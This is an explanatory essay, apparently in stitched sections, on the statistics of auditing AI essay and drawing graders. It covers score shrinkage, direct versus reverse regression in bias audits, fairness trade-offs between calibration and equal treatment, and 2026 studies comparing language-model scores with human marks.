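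The philosopher Igor Douven made a similar argument about rating scales in 2018. As *Pitch accent speakers exhibit speech-to-song transformation accompanied by reduced musicality ratings* summarizes it, an extreme answer usually requires strong evidence, so someone who finds a case ambiguous can reasonably answer near the middle. On this view, a marker who gives a puzzling essay a 3 out of 5 may be reporting a best estimate.

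A rival explanation is that people dislike the ends of a scale. *Zero party data between hype and hope* describes survey respondents as often conservative and more willing to tick "agree" than "strongly agree". The studies of AI judges that Zhang and colleagues cite similarly describe models as avoiding extreme ratings. But both explanations predict that scores will cluster near the middle, so such a cluster can't show which one is right.

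An experiment by Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2020) is harder to reconcile with optimal shrinkage. Participants bid in an auction and then reported, with money at stake, how likely they thought various bids from their opponent were. The researchers had told them that every bid in the range was equally likely, but most reported beliefs that peaked somewhere inside the range. They had no noisy observation to correct and, given what they had been told, no reason to favour the interior. Crosetto and colleagues suggest that participants may have held coherent beliefs that differed from what they had been told. That would make the results compatible with a Bayesian explanation, but almost any pattern would be if researchers could choose the prior after seeing the answers.

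Central tendency may also be a habit of individual raters. Eckes and Jin (2021), in *Measuring Rater Centrality Effects in Writing Assessment*, analysed ratings from writing tests for admission to higher education in Germany. They separately estimated each rater's severity and tendency to use the middle of a four-category scale. Raters differed in both, and the two were only moderately correlated in one dataset and uncorrelated in the other. These differences are consistent with a stable personal style, but raters who are less sure of their readings should also stay closer to the middle.

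*Regressive Judgment* argues that any judgement imperfectly correlated with its target must be regressive, so explanations that appeal only to bias are incomplete. That is true of standardized scores but not always of raw ones. In the running example, the original judge's raw scores have a correlation of 0.82 with true quality, but their slope on true quality is still one.

An auditor could distinguish shrinkage from avoidance of extreme scores by using essays whose average is far from the middle of the scale. If the essays average 85 out of 100, a grader that shrinks optimally will pull uncertain scores towards 85, while one that avoids extremes will pull them towards 50. Showing the grader less of each essay should strengthen the pull towards 85 but needn't change the pull towards 50.

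### What optimal shrinkage costs

Brennan writes that the smaller error of shrunken scores comes "at a substantial price", and lists bias first. Among people with the same true score, the estimates are too low on average if that score is above the mean and too high if it is below. Among people with the same observed score, the errors still average zero. Kelley's formula also needs a population mean, and a person who belongs to several populations can have a different estimate for each.

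In the running example, the bias is largest for essays far from the average. The shrunken judge gives an essay truly worth 90 an average score of 82, with an expected squared error of 92, compared with 50 for the original judge. The original judge is more accurate for any essay more than about 16 points from the average, which is roughly one essay in nine. Shrinkage still reduces error overall because the other eight in nine are closer to the average.

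Shrinkage also makes top marks rarer. Assuming bell curves, 67 of every 1,000 essays are truly worth 80 or more. The original judge gives 80 or more to 110 of the 1,000, and the shrunken judge to only 33. A school that uses the shrunken judge and awards distinctions at 80 will give about half as many as the essays deserve. An essay truly worth exactly 80 has about a one-in-seven chance of getting one. Lowering the cut-off to about 77 would restore the right number, though some would go to the wrong essays. If a missed distinction and an undeserved one are equally bad, 80 is still the best cut-off because it makes the fewest mistakes. An essay that the shrunken judge scores at 80 is equally likely to be truly above or below 80.

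Differences between essays shrink as well. Two essays that differ by ten points in true quality get scores that differ by 6.7 points on average, and scoring more essays doesn't restore the full gap. Suppose that one AI system's outputs have an average true quality of 70 and another's average 60, and the judge pulls every score a third of the way towards 65. Even after thousands of outputs, the systems' average scores will be about 68 and 62. Averaging removes almost all the random error, so shrinkage is no longer useful, but the judge has already shrunk each score. A developer who knows the shrinkage factor can correct for it by dividing the gap between the average scores by 0.67.

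Shrinkage doesn't change the order of the essays as long as the judge shrinks every score by the same proportion towards the same average. The order can change when the evidence is better for some essays than for others. If two essays have a raw score of 80 but the judge's error variance is 0.5 for one and 2 for the other, Kelley's formula gives them 75 and 70. Both are the best available estimates, but the second essay scores five points lower only because it was harder to judge accurately.

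## How a grader without favouritism can show a gap between groups

A judge can give one group of writers a higher average score without favouritism, because that group's essays may be better. *Misconceptions about Group Differences in Average Test Scores* (2025), from the US National Council on Measurement in Education, compares blaming a test for group differences in average scores to blaming a thermometer for global warming. To control for quality, auditors add the human mark to the regression and check whether a gap remains between essays with the same mark. But the human mark is a noisy measure of quality, and the noise can create a gap even if the judge treats both groups alike.

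### Goldberger's formula

In the running example, suppose the stronger group's essays average 70 in true quality and the weaker group's average 60. The gap is ten points, or 1 in the model's units. Within each group, quality still has a variance of 1 and each error still has a variance of 0.5. The judge gives no credit for group membership.

Some of the essays that the human marked 80 got a lucky mark, and luck played a larger part in the weaker group, where 80 is 20 points above the average instead of 10. The average true quality of these essays is 70 plus two-thirds of 10 in the stronger group, which is 76.7, and 60 plus two-thirds of 20 in the weaker group, which is 73.3. The judge is right on average in both groups, so its average marks are also 76.7 and 73.3. To the auditor, the judge seems to favour the stronger group by 3.3 points.

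The economist Goldberger (1984), in *Reverse Regression and Salary Discrimination*, derived the general result for pay, with salary in place of the judge's score and a measured qualification in place of the human mark. Suppose that the judge adds b points for each point of true quality and f points for belonging to the stronger group, so that f is the true favouritism. The judge's average scores for the two groups then differ by f + b × quality gap. The average human marks differ by the quality gap alone. Direct regression fits a slope of b × reliability within the groups, so it attributes b × reliability × quality gap to the difference in human marks. The group coefficient is the remainder:

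group coefficient = f + (1 − reliability) × b × quality gap

In the example, this is 0 + 1/3 × 1 × 1, or 0.33. Marking more essays would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to zero. With a reliability of 0.45, which Narayanan estimated for one expert's ratings of relevance, a fair judge would seem to favour the stronger group by 55% of the quality gap.

The formula requires the reliability within groups. An auditor who pools two groups of equal size will get a reliability of 0.71 instead of 0.67, because the difference between the groups adds to the variance in quality. Correcting with 0.71 would remove only 0.29 of the spurious gap of 0.33.

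Reverse regression gives the opposite answer. Among the essays that the judge scored 80, the average human mark is 76.7 in the stronger group and 73.3 in the weaker one. The stronger group's essays got the same score despite better human marks, so the judge now seems biased against that group by 0.33 in units of the human's marks. Goldberger divides this by the reverse slope to convert it to units of the judge's scores, which gives 0.5 against the stronger group. The same essays therefore yield estimates of +0.33 and −0.5 for a judge with no favouritism.

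The control variable can be something other than a human mark. *Measuring Model Fairness under Noisy Covariates* (2021) considers audits of models that score comments for toxicity. An auditor who wants to compare groups on comments about the same topic may have to use another model to guess the topic, and that model's mistakes can distort the measured bias. The problem also affects regressions that test whether a judge prefers its own outputs, where the two groups are the judge's outputs and all other outputs.

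### The dispute over pay discrimination

Economists and psychologists had found this problem in pay records by the late 1970s. Goldberger describes a study of 119 men and 153 women on the faculty of the University of Illinois. Men earned about $2,000 more than women with the same number of publications, which suggests that the university favoured men. But women had published about two fewer articles in five years than men with the same salary, which suggests that it favoured women. US census figures on men's incomes in 1959 show the same pattern by race. Among men with four years of high school, the median income was $5,529 for white men and $3,735 for non-white men. Among men who earned between $5,000 and $6,000, the median schooling was 11.4 years for white men and 10.4 years for non-white men.

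The direction of the regression could matter in court. Conway and Roberts analysed the salaries of 274 employees of a Chicago bank, controlling for education, experience and age. Their direct regression gave an estimate of 0.148 on a logarithmic scale, meaning that men earned about 16% more than women with the same qualifications. Goldberger converted their reverse regression to the same scale and got 0.031, or about 3%. He points out that the reverse method was obviously attractive to employers, and that some had already used it to defend themselves against discrimination suits.

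Supporters of reverse regression argued that recorded qualifications measure productivity imperfectly, so direct regression exaggerates discrimination and reverse regression corrects this. Goldberger agreed that direct regression exaggerates discrimination if a single qualification is a noisy measure of productivity and men score higher on it. But reverse regression is unbiased only if pay depends on productivity and sex alone, and any randomness in pay biases it in the opposite direction. For an AI judge, the equivalent condition is that the judge measures quality without error, which is not safe to assume in an audit.

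Goldberger also questioned whether qualifications are noisy readings of productivity at all. Some may be causes of it, as when training makes an employee better at the job. Suppose that

productivity = b × qualification + other influences

and that the other influences are unrelated to both the qualification and sex. Men and women with the same qualification are then equally productive on average, so direct regression is unbiased even though the qualification predicts productivity imperfectly. Reverse regression underestimates the premium paid to men, even if pay contains no randomness. In one of Goldberger's numerical examples, men receive a true premium of 1. Direct regression recovers it exactly, while reverse regression gives −1.5, as if the employer discriminated against men.

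The two models differ in whether a productivity gap between the groups remains after the auditor controls for the qualification. Human marks usually fit the noisy-reading model better, because a mark doesn't make an essay good. The causal model is a closer fit when the auditor controls for something that does make an answer good, such as the number of facts it gets right.

The causal model has the same structure as Berkson error. Moving every human mark a third of the way towards 65 corrected the slope for a single population, but with two groups it would still leave a group coefficient of 0.33. To bring the coefficient to zero for a fair judge, the auditor would have to move each mark towards the average of its own group. This works only if the human marks have the right average in each group.

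### Testing the models and bounding the truth

Goldberger proposed a test for records that contain several qualifications. If all of them are noisy measures of the same productivity, a separate reverse regression for each should give the same estimate of discrimination, apart from sampling error. In a 1976 national survey, schooling gave an estimate of 0.50 in favour of men on the logarithmic scale, while time in the job gave 0.26 and experience 0.95, both in favour of women. The test firmly rejected the model. Green and Ferber (1984), in *Employment Discrimination*, applied the method to faculty salaries at a large university, got 11 statistically inconsistent estimates, and concluded that reverse regression was biased there.

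The Chicago bank's data passed the test, although the six estimates looked very different. But passing is weak evidence for reverse regression, because randomness in pay would bias all the estimates equally, so they would still agree. The same could happen in an audit of an AI judge. If three human raters marked the essays in the running example with independent errors, each reverse regression would give the same wrong answer of −0.5.

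In *Reverse Regression, Collinearity, and Employment Discrimination*, Whiteside and Narayanan (1989) blamed the conflict between the two methods on collinearity, meaning correlation among the predictors. Iwata (1991) replied in *A Note on Reverse Regression, Collinearity, and Employment Discrimination* that they had misunderstood how partial and multiple correlations are related. The running example also counts against the collinearity explanation, because if neither score contained any error, both group coefficients would be zero, however strongly group and quality were correlated.

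Under certain conditions, the true value lies between the two estimates, as it does between −0.5 and 0.33 in the example. Williams (2015), in *Discrimination*, derives these bounds for a single qualification measured with error, where the error is independent of group, true qualification and the randomness in pay. The derivation also assumes that men are better qualified on average and that pay rises with productivity. Hull (2015), in *14.662 Recitation 10*, adds that the bounds are tighter when the groups are closer in average qualification.

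The bounds can fail if the audit controls for several noisy measures. In another of Goldberger's examples, with two such measures, the true premium is 1, but the direct estimate is 2.33 and the reverse estimate is 1.27, so both are too high. The bounds can also fail if the human marks are unfair. If the human gives every essay from the stronger group ten extra points, direct regression will show the fair judge favouring the weaker group by 3.3 points, and the converted reverse estimate will show it favouring that group by 20. An auditor could not tell from the two sets of scores that the favouritism was the human's.

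Williams says both kinds of regression are somewhat out of style among economists, because records rarely include every characteristic that affects productivity. Researchers have also turned to experiments, such as sending employers equivalent résumés under different names.

### Kelley's paradox

So far the judge's scores have been raw. If a developer adds shrinkage to make the judge more accurate, each score moves towards an average, and with two groups the developer has to choose which average to use.

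One option is to pull every score a third of the way towards the overall average of 65. A raw score of 80 becomes 75 whichever group the writer belongs to, so essays of equal true quality get equal scores on average. But among essays that now score 75, true quality averages 76.7 in the stronger group and 73.3 in the weaker one, so the judge underrates the stronger group's essays and overrates the weaker group's.

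The other option is to pull each score towards the average of the writer's own group, following Kelley's formula for cases where group membership carries information about quality. A raw score of 80 then becomes 76.7 in the stronger group and 73.3 in the weaker one. These scores are calibrated in both groups, so essays with the same score are equally good on average. But an essay truly worth 75 now gets an average score of 73.3 if its writer belongs to the stronger group and 70 if its writer belongs to the weaker one. The adjustment that makes scores most accurate also gives the weaker group lower scores for equally good work, which psychometricians call Kelley's paradox.

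The table gives both gaps in points. The first is how much higher the stronger group scores at equal true quality. The second is how much better its essays are at equal score.

| Judge's scores | Gap at equal true quality | Gap at equal score | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0 | 3.3 | 50 |
| Shrunk towards 65 | 0 | 3.3 | 36 |
| Shrunk towards group average | 3.3 | 0 | 33 |

Most of the gain in accuracy comes from shrinkage itself. Shrinking scores towards group averages instead of the overall average reduces the typical error only from 6.0 points to 5.8, but creates a 3.3-point difference between equally good essays. If the developer pulls scores towards a point halfway between the overall average and the group's own, the gap is split into two gaps of 1.7 points each, without reducing the total.

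Of the three judges in the table, only the most accurate has favouritism, of 3.3 points. Reverse regression wouldn't detect it, because here too the groups have equal average human marks at equal judge scores. Direct regression would detect it but overestimate it at 5.6 points.

### Why both gaps cannot vanish

A calibrated judge must show at least one of the two gaps unless it is perfect or the groups are equally good. If it had no gap at equal score, its scores would be calibrated within each group, so the groups' average scores would differ by the full ten points, like their true quality. If it also had no gap at equal true quality, the average scores could differ only because the groups differ in quality. But when a calibrated judge has imperfect evidence, its scores rise by less than one point per point of true quality. In this example they rise by two-thirds of a point, so the averages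 would differ by only 6.7 points.

Kleinberg and colleagues and Chouldechova proved similar results for yes-or-no outcomes in 2016 and 2017. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, extend them to cases where a score violates the requirements only partly. For a yes-or-no outcome and a score that is calibrated overall, they prove that

weighted gaps at equal outcome + weighted gaps at equal score = average squared error × difference in group share

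The last term is the difference between a group's share of the people who have the outcome and its share of those who don't. The weights are largest where both groups have many people, and gaps in opposite directions can cancel.

A more accurate score therefore has a smaller total gap. A fix that leaves accuracy unchanged can only reduce one gap by increasing another, and a fix that reduces accuracy increases the total. Elzayn and Goldin observed this when they trained models on records from COMPAS, a tool that many US states use to predict reoffending. Penalizing the models for a gap between people with the same outcome reduced that gap but increased the gap between people with the same score, and the total rose because accuracy fell.

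The proof doesn't carry over to every score on a continuous scale. In Elzayn and Goldin's counterexample, true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the score depends only on which half a case is in: 0.25 for the lower half and 0.75 for the upper. One group makes up 10% of the lower half and 90% of the upper half, but within each half, group membership is unrelated to the true value. Both gaps are zero, although the score is imperfect and the groups differ. The conflict still holds if a group's share steadily rises or falls with true value and the average score never rises by more than one point per point of true value. The running example meets both conditions, but the counterexample breaks the second because its score jumps by half a point at the midpoint.

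### Which gap is unfair

The public argument over COMPAS was about the same two gaps. In 2016, ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. But Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, which recounts the dispute, notes that the principle of treating like cases alike can't settle it, because "like cases" could mean people with the same outcome or people with the same score.

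The case for closing the gap at equal score is that a score should be equally good evidence about everyone. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) argues that, of eleven proposed statistical criteria, only this kind of calibration might be necessary for fairness. A clearly fair algorithm can violate all the others, even when the outcome is equally common across groups. Ignoring group differences can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. In *Designing equitable algorithms* (2023), Asian patients whose race-blind estimated risk of diabetes was 1.15% actually had a rate close to 2%. Elzayn and Goldin add that anyone who uses miscalibrated scores has an incentive to take group membership into account informally.

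One objection is that everyone belongs to many groups, and an imperfect score can't be calibrated for all of them, as Hu argues in work cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Calibration for one pair of groups therefore doesn't guarantee that a score means the same thing for everyone. Brennan's point about people who belong to several populations raises the same problem for graders. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, observes that people don't think a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring is unfair bias, and doubts that algorithms should be judged differently.

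The argument for closing the gap at equal true quality is that people who have done equally well deserve equal treatment. *Bias in Selection*, a report from the US testing organization ACT, proposed a version of this for hiring and college admissions, in which applicants who would succeed have the same chance of selection whatever their group. The argument is especially strong for essay marks, since a student whose mark moves towards a group average gains or loses points because of other people's essays. But when the score is a forecast, as with the diabetes risk, the person being scored usually benefits from the most accurate estimate. A school could reasonably use group averages to predict which students will need help and still refuse to use them when awarding marks.

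### When the evidence is better for one group

A gap can also arise between groups with the same average quality. Suppose both groups average 65 with a standard deviation of 10, but the judge's raw scores have a reliability of 0.8 in one group and 0.5 in the other, perhaps because the second group's essays are shorter. A calibrated judge keeps 80% of each raw score's distance from the average in the first group and 50% in the second.

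An essay truly worth 85 points is two standard deviations above average. It gets 81 points in the first group (1.6 standard deviations above average) and 75 in the second (1.0 above). Below the average, the second group gets the higher scores, so an essay truly worth 45 gets 49 in the first group and 55 in the second. *Regressive Judgment* identifies such unequal regression as a source of systematic bias in human judgement too.

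Neither group does better overall, so a regression with a single group coefficient could miss the problem. An auditor has to let the slope differ between groups. But the judge may not be the cause of a difference in slopes. If a judge with no shrinkage treats both groups alike but the human marks have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, essays that the human places two standard deviations of true quality above average will also get judge scores averaging 1.6 and 1.0 standard deviations above it, respectively.

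Which group benefits depends on the cut-off. Assuming normal distributions, 67 of every 1,000 essays in each group are truly worth 80 or more, but the calibrated judge gives 80 or more to 47 per 1,000 in the first group and only 17 in the second. At a pass mark of 50, the second group does better, with 17 failures per 1,000 against 47 in the first. Removing the shrinkage would reverse both results. The raw scores would put 90 essays per 1,000 in the first group and 144 in the second at 80 or more, because the second group's scores are noisier and so reach the extremes more often.

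Whether this is unfair again depends on the standard. The calibrated scores mean the same thing in both groups, so they pass Hedden's test. But equally good essays get different expected scores, so the judge favours the first group's strong writers and the second group's weak ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Lazar and Stone's view that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably harming predictions for others. On that view, the school should get better evidence about the second group, perhaps by asking for longer essays. Raising that group's reliability to 0.8 would close the gap without changing how the judge treats the first group.

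## Studies that compare AI graders with human scores

A low slope can come from noisy human scores, from shrinkage, or from a judge that can't tell which essays are better. An auditor needs the correlation and spread of the scores, as well as the slope, to estimate how much each cause contributes. Several studies from 2026 publish enough of these figures for a rough estimate.

### Compression on school essays

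In November 2026, Rangel and Davalos gave 22 language models the same rubric and had them score essays by US students in grades 6 to 10 on a scale of 1 to 6. The essays came from ASAP 2.0, a public collection with human scores. The 18 models with downloadable weights scored 1,000 essays each, while the four proprietary Claude models scored only the first 50.

The 18 open models' scores clustered in the middle. The models gave a 2, 3 or 4 in 97% of cases, compared with 85% for the humans, and the median model's scores had 0.62 times the spread of the human scores. Essays that humans scored 1 averaged 2.15 from the models, and essays that humans scored 6 averaged 4.00, although only ten essays had a human score of 6.

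The median correlation between model and human scores was 0.53, so the two regression slopes are roughly

model's score on human score: 0.53 × 0.62 = 0.33

human score on model's score: 0.53 ÷ 0.62 = 0.85

These are approximations from published medians. The median correlation and the median spread may belong to different models, and 0.53 is a correlation between ranks. But two other results from the study fit them. The average model score rose by 1.85 points between essays that humans scored 1 and essays that they scored 6, or 0.37 per point. The other check uses quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), an agreement statistic that equals 1 for identical scores and 0 for chance agreement, and that penalizes large disagreements more heavily than small ones. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* gives an approximation for it:

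QWK ≈ correlation × 2 × spread A × spread B ÷ (spread A² + spread B² + difference in means²)

With equal means, a correlation of 0.53 and a spread ratio of 0.62 give a QWK of 0.47. The actual median was 0.48.

The first slope suggests severe compression. Only the second tests calibration, and it suggests that the models' scores vary slightly too much for the evidence behind them. A developer who wanted to minimize the squared error in predicting the human scores would have to pull the models' scores about 15% closer to the average, not spread them out.

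Rangel and Davalos tried to spread out the best model's scores by using 100 human-scored essays to set new boundaries between score levels, so that its scores reached the ends of the scale more often. The model then gave the right score to 53% of the essays that humans had scored 5 or 6, up from 9%. But, as one would expect, it was off by two or more points on 19.6% of all essays, up from 6.6%, and QWK fell from 0.575 to 0.538. The method is crude because the model gives only whole-number scores, which leaves few places to put a boundary.

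Rangel and Davalos's results only partly support their conclusion that LLM scoring is "limited by calibration, not model capacity". Rescaling the average of the three best models gave a QWK of 0.621, and adding essay length raised it to 0.758. Most of the improvement therefore came from new information about the essays rather than from rescaling.

### How much of the slope human noise explains

*Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models* (Ormerod and Kehat, 2025) reports a QWK of 0.745 between ASAP 2.0's human raters. If the raters are equally severe and spread their scores equally, this roughly equals the correlation between their scores, which estimates the reliability of a single rater. An unbiased judge with a true slope of one would then have a slope of about 0.75 in an audit against one rater. The median model's slope was 0.33, and dividing by 0.745 to correct for the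 rater's unreliability raises it only to 0.44. If the published scores combine two raters, their reliability is about 0.85, and the corrected slope is 0.38.

The human scores in the sample average 2.94. With a reliability of 0.745, the essays that humans scored 6 have an average true quality of about 5.2, and those scored 1 average about 1.5. Regression to the mean therefore explains about 0.8 of the 2-point gap at the top and 0.5 of the 1.15-point gap at the bottom, or roughly two-fifths of each.

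Weak evidence can explain the rest. After correction for human noise, the median model's scores have a correlation of about 0.61 with true quality. A grader that had evidence of that quality and minimized its squared error would have a slope on true quality of 0.61², or 0.38. The median model's corrected slope is slightly higher, at 0.44. This doesn't show that the models shrink their scores to account for uncertainty, since a habit of giving 3s could produce the same spread. But it does mean that the scores' main fault, judged against the human ones, is that they often rank essays differently from the raters, which stretching the scale can't fix.

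These findings may not apply to the strongest models. On the 50 essays they graded, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 reached a QWK of 0.748 and 0.734, about the same as the agreement between two human raters. The 95% intervals are wide (0.59 to 0.85 for Fable 5.1) and overlap with those of the best open models, so the sample is too small to show how much better the two Claude models are.

### The same pattern in university marks

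Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three UK universities. The slopes of the model's mark on the human mark were even lower, between 0.25 and 0.30, and the spread of the models' marks was 0.46 to 0.83 times that of the human marks, depending on the model and university.

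Each assignment had only one human mark, so the study can't estimate the reliability of those marks. Corsi and colleagues cite earlier research in which the marks given by pairs of markers on compulsory units of UK psychology degrees had correlations from 0.47 to 0.93. Even if reliability were as low as 0.47, correcting for it would raise a slope of 0.27 only to 0.57.

To separate severity from compression, they estimated two corrections on a fifth of the assignments and applied them to the rest. Adding 3.9 points to every Claude mark lowered the average error from 7.39 points to 6.71. Stretching the marks as well, to match the human spread, raised the average error to 7.58, although QWK improved. Stretching moves marks further from the average, so it magnifies mistakes along with real differences between assignments. As with the school essays, the models' marks varied less than the human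 marks, but not too little given how well the models could distinguish better work from worse.

Telling the three models how the human grades were distributed made Claude and Gemini more accurate. Adding an instruction to counteract compression didn't help any of the three.

Corsi and colleagues also conclude that the three models share their errors, because their departures from the human mark still correlated at 0.74 to 0.78 after controlling for that mark. Errors in the human marks would account for part of that correlation. If two judges like the one in the running example had independent errors, their scores would still correlate at 0.4 after controlling for the human mark, because both respond to true quality that the human mark doesn't capture. The reported correlations are higher, but the human marks may also be noisier than in the example.

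A smaller study shows how the choice of essays can exaggerate compression. In *MAGIC*, Jordan, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that a Gemma model's scores for 48 practice essays for the GRE, a US graduate admissions test, stayed near the middle while human scores used the whole range. The essays were published samples with commentaries, and a testing organization has reason to choose such samples from every score level. Choosing essays evenly across the human scale increases the spread of the human scores more than that of the judge's scores, so the ratio of the judge's spread to the human spread falls even if the judge's average at each human score stays the same.

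### Whether the models undervalue length

On the school essays, essay length correlated at 0.73 with the human scores and at 0.42 with the median model's scores. Rangel and Davalos call this length insensitivity. The median model overscored the shortest fifth of essays by 0.52 points and underscored the longest fifth by 0.78. Length alone, converted to scores using 100 human-scored essays, reached a QWK of 0.688, higher than any open model reached on its own.

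Part of the difference between 0.73 and 0.42 would arise even if the models and the humans valued length equally, because noisier scores correlate less with everything. If the errors in both sets of scores were unrelated to length, the models' expected correlation with length would be

0.53 × 0.73 ÷ 0.745 = 0.52

The median model's 0.42 is lower than this, and no model exceeded 0.51. So noise can explain about two-thirds of the difference, and the rest suggests that the models give less credit than the raters for length or for something correlated with it. But if the published scores combine two raters, the expected correlation is 0.45, and noise can explain almost all of the difference.

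Across the seven essay questions, the models agreed best with the humans where the two sets of scores had the most similar correlations with essay length. The raters' use of length could cause the disagreement, but this comparison doesn't establish that either. The models could also have graded some questions less accurately, which would lower both their agreement with the humans and their correlation with length.

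If the models do give less credit for length, the human raters may be giving too much. Rangel and Davalos suggest that a model that gives length less weight may be closer to what the rubric describes. In that case, some of the agreement between the human raters comes from a shared preference for long essays, and a reliability of 0.745 overstates how well they measure quality. Alternatively, longer essays may deserve their scores because they develop more ideas. A correlation can't distinguish these explanations, but an experiment that lengthens essays without adding content could.

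Corsi and colleagues also compared the university marks with 33 measurable features of the text, such as vocabulary and sentence complexity. The combined mark of the three models was reliably correlated with 20 of them, and the human mark with only five. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that averaging three models removes some noise, which raises such correlations. The models' mark correlated more strongly than the human mark with 29 of the 33 features at Manchester Metropolitan, but with only 14 at Nottingham.

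### How the ends of a scale flatten the line

Noise in a judge's own scores doesn't normally change the slope, but it can lower the slope when the scale has fixed ends. On a scale from 0 to 5, a judge can't overrate a drawing that deserves a 5 or underrate one that deserves a 0, so any error on those drawings moves the score toward the middle.

Suppose a judge's scores are one point off in 40% of cases, half too high and half too low, before any score above 5 is changed to 5 and any below 0 to 0. Drawings that deserve a 5 then get 4.8 on average, and those that deserve a 0 get 0.2. With equal numbers of drawings at each level, the slope is 0.94, even though the original errors were equally likely to go up or down. If the judge is instead one point off in 40% of cases at every level, including 0 and 5, the averages are 4.6 and 0.4 and the slope is 0.89. In both versions, more frequent errors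 lower the slope further.

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a study of AI graders on the clock-drawing test, which clinicians use as a quick check for cognitive impairment. Very low scores are the most worrying. The researchers took 597 drawings from a US survey of older people, with 100 at each score from 1 to 5 and all 97 available drawings that scored 0. They compared language models given only a written rubric with a vision model trained on other drawings from the same survey and their human scores.

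GPT-5's slope was 0.049 lower than the vision model's (95% interval 0.002 to 0.096). GPT-5 also erred towards the centre more often (34.0% against 25.6%). These figures appear to be shares of all 597 drawings, not of each model's errors, since the published test statistic fits that sample size. The published error measures imply that GPT-5 missed the human score on roughly 57% of the drawings and the vision model on roughly 42%. About 60% of each model's errors therefore went towards the centre, and GPT-5's rate was higher because it made more errors overall.

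GPT-5's higher error rate can also account for much of the 0.049 difference in slope. If both models made only one-point errors, the higher rate would lower GPT-5's slope relative to the vision model's by about 0.03 or 0.04, depending on which version of the calculation above is used. That leaves little of the difference to be explained by a separate tendency to avoid extreme scores, though the published figures are too coarse to rule one out.

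### What the shared labels rule out

Comparing the two models' slopes is more informative than looking at one slope alone, because both models graded the same drawings and were compared with the same human scores. Random mistakes in the human scores would flatten both lines by the same factor, so they can't explain why one line is flatter than the other.

Random mistakes are a serious concern at the bottom of this scale. Only 97 of about 12,700 drawings in the test portion of the survey had a score of 0, so mistakes on even a small fraction of the many drawings that deserve a 1 could account for a large share of the 0s. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97, and it might have been right about some of them. But the vision model didn't consistently err in one direction, and it couldn't have learned to predict random mistakes.

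However, the vision model could have learned the raters' systematic errors, because training on the survey's scores teaches a model how these raters apply the rubric, including any habits that depart from it. If the raters are too harsh on a certain kind of drawing, the vision model will be too, and its errors will correlate with theirs. That raises its slope without making it a better judge of the drawings. The comparison therefore shows that a model can match these raters more closely than GPT-5 does, but not that all of GPT-5's differences from them are mistakes.

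GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 of the 100 drawings that humans scored 4 but to only 22 of the 100 that humans scored 5, which fits poorly with compression. Zhang and colleagues argue that because the model can give a 5, it has a scoring tendency and not a problem of perception, but a judge that only compresses its scores would still give more 5s to the better drawings. The difference of four drawings is well within chance, so the simplest explanation is that GPT-5 couldn't tell the two groups apart by the raters' standard. The rubric didn't help much, since it describes a 4 as "reasonably accurate" and a 5 as an "accurate depiction".

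Showing GPT-5 thirty scored examples, five for each level, raised its accuracy on drawings with a human score of 5 from 22% to 52%, as would be expected if it had lacked information about the raters' threshold for a 5. For drawings with a human score of 0, the examples raised accuracy only from 35% to 41%. Even without examples, GPT-5's scores distinguished these drawings from those with a human 1, since it gave a 0 to about a third of the first group and to only two drawings in the second. But its standard for giving a 0 was much stricter than the raters'. This is the study's most worrying result for patients, because the model makes the most impaired drawings look less serious.

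A scale's end points can also affect a judge's scores. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, tested scales with different end points and converted the scores to a 100-point scale. On scales from 1 to 2, 3 to 4 and 6 to 7, between 14% and 16% of converted scores differed by more than 10 points from those on a 0-to-5 scale. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, 81.5% did. This may be because the judge favours round numbers. An excellent answer that gets a 7 instead of a 7.2 loses 20 points in the conversion.

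### Severity hidden behind similar correlations

In an August 2026 audit, Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and methods before collecting any scores, which left less room to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. On the 977 Brazilian exam essays, the twelve models' correlations with the human marks all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, but the highest and lowest average marks were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale. An auditor who chose a judge by its correlation would have learned almost nothing about how harshly it marks.

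Trained human raters differ from each other much less than the models do. On four sets of English school essays, two raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the score range, while the averages of 11 of the models spanned 15% to 33% of it. Eleven judges will naturally span a wider range than two, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations and found that the models' were 8 to 15 times as large as those implied by the pair of raters.

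Severity of this size can change many pass/fail decisions. With the pass mark at 600, 56% of all essays in the sample passed under the human reference but failed under one of the harshest models. Correcting that model's average score using 100 human-scored essays cut this share to 10%, but 16% of essays then passed when they should have failed. Severity can also change between versions of a model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same Brazilian essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5.

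The audit also tested for compression. The models scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human marks and the strongest fifth 216 points below them. Noise in the human marks would produce the same pattern, so Sunkavalli checked for it on the English essays, which had two independent raters. The check grouped essays by the first rater's mark, then compared the models' scores with the second rater's.

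In the running example, essays that the first rater marks 80 have an average true quality of 75, so both the judge and the second rater give them 75 on average. Their average scores are equal at every mark the first rater gives, so the noise no longer looks like compression. In the real data, all 11 models still showed compression on two of the four essay sets. On another set it disappeared, and on a set of long narratives the models separated weak and strong essays more than the second rater did.

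Compression is therefore common among LLM graders but not universal, and a study that uses one set of essays can't show that it is a property of the model. The check also removes only the effect of human noise, so a grader that shrinks its scores by exactly the right amount would still show compression.

### Limits of the human benchmark

Studies of this kind often compare the judge's agreement with humans to the humans' agreement with each other. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) points out that this can favor the judge if researchers compare it with an average of several raters but compare each human with only one other, because an average is less noisy than one rater's scores. The paper recommends holding out each rater in turn and comparing both that rater and the judge with the rest, which requires at least four raters to work well.

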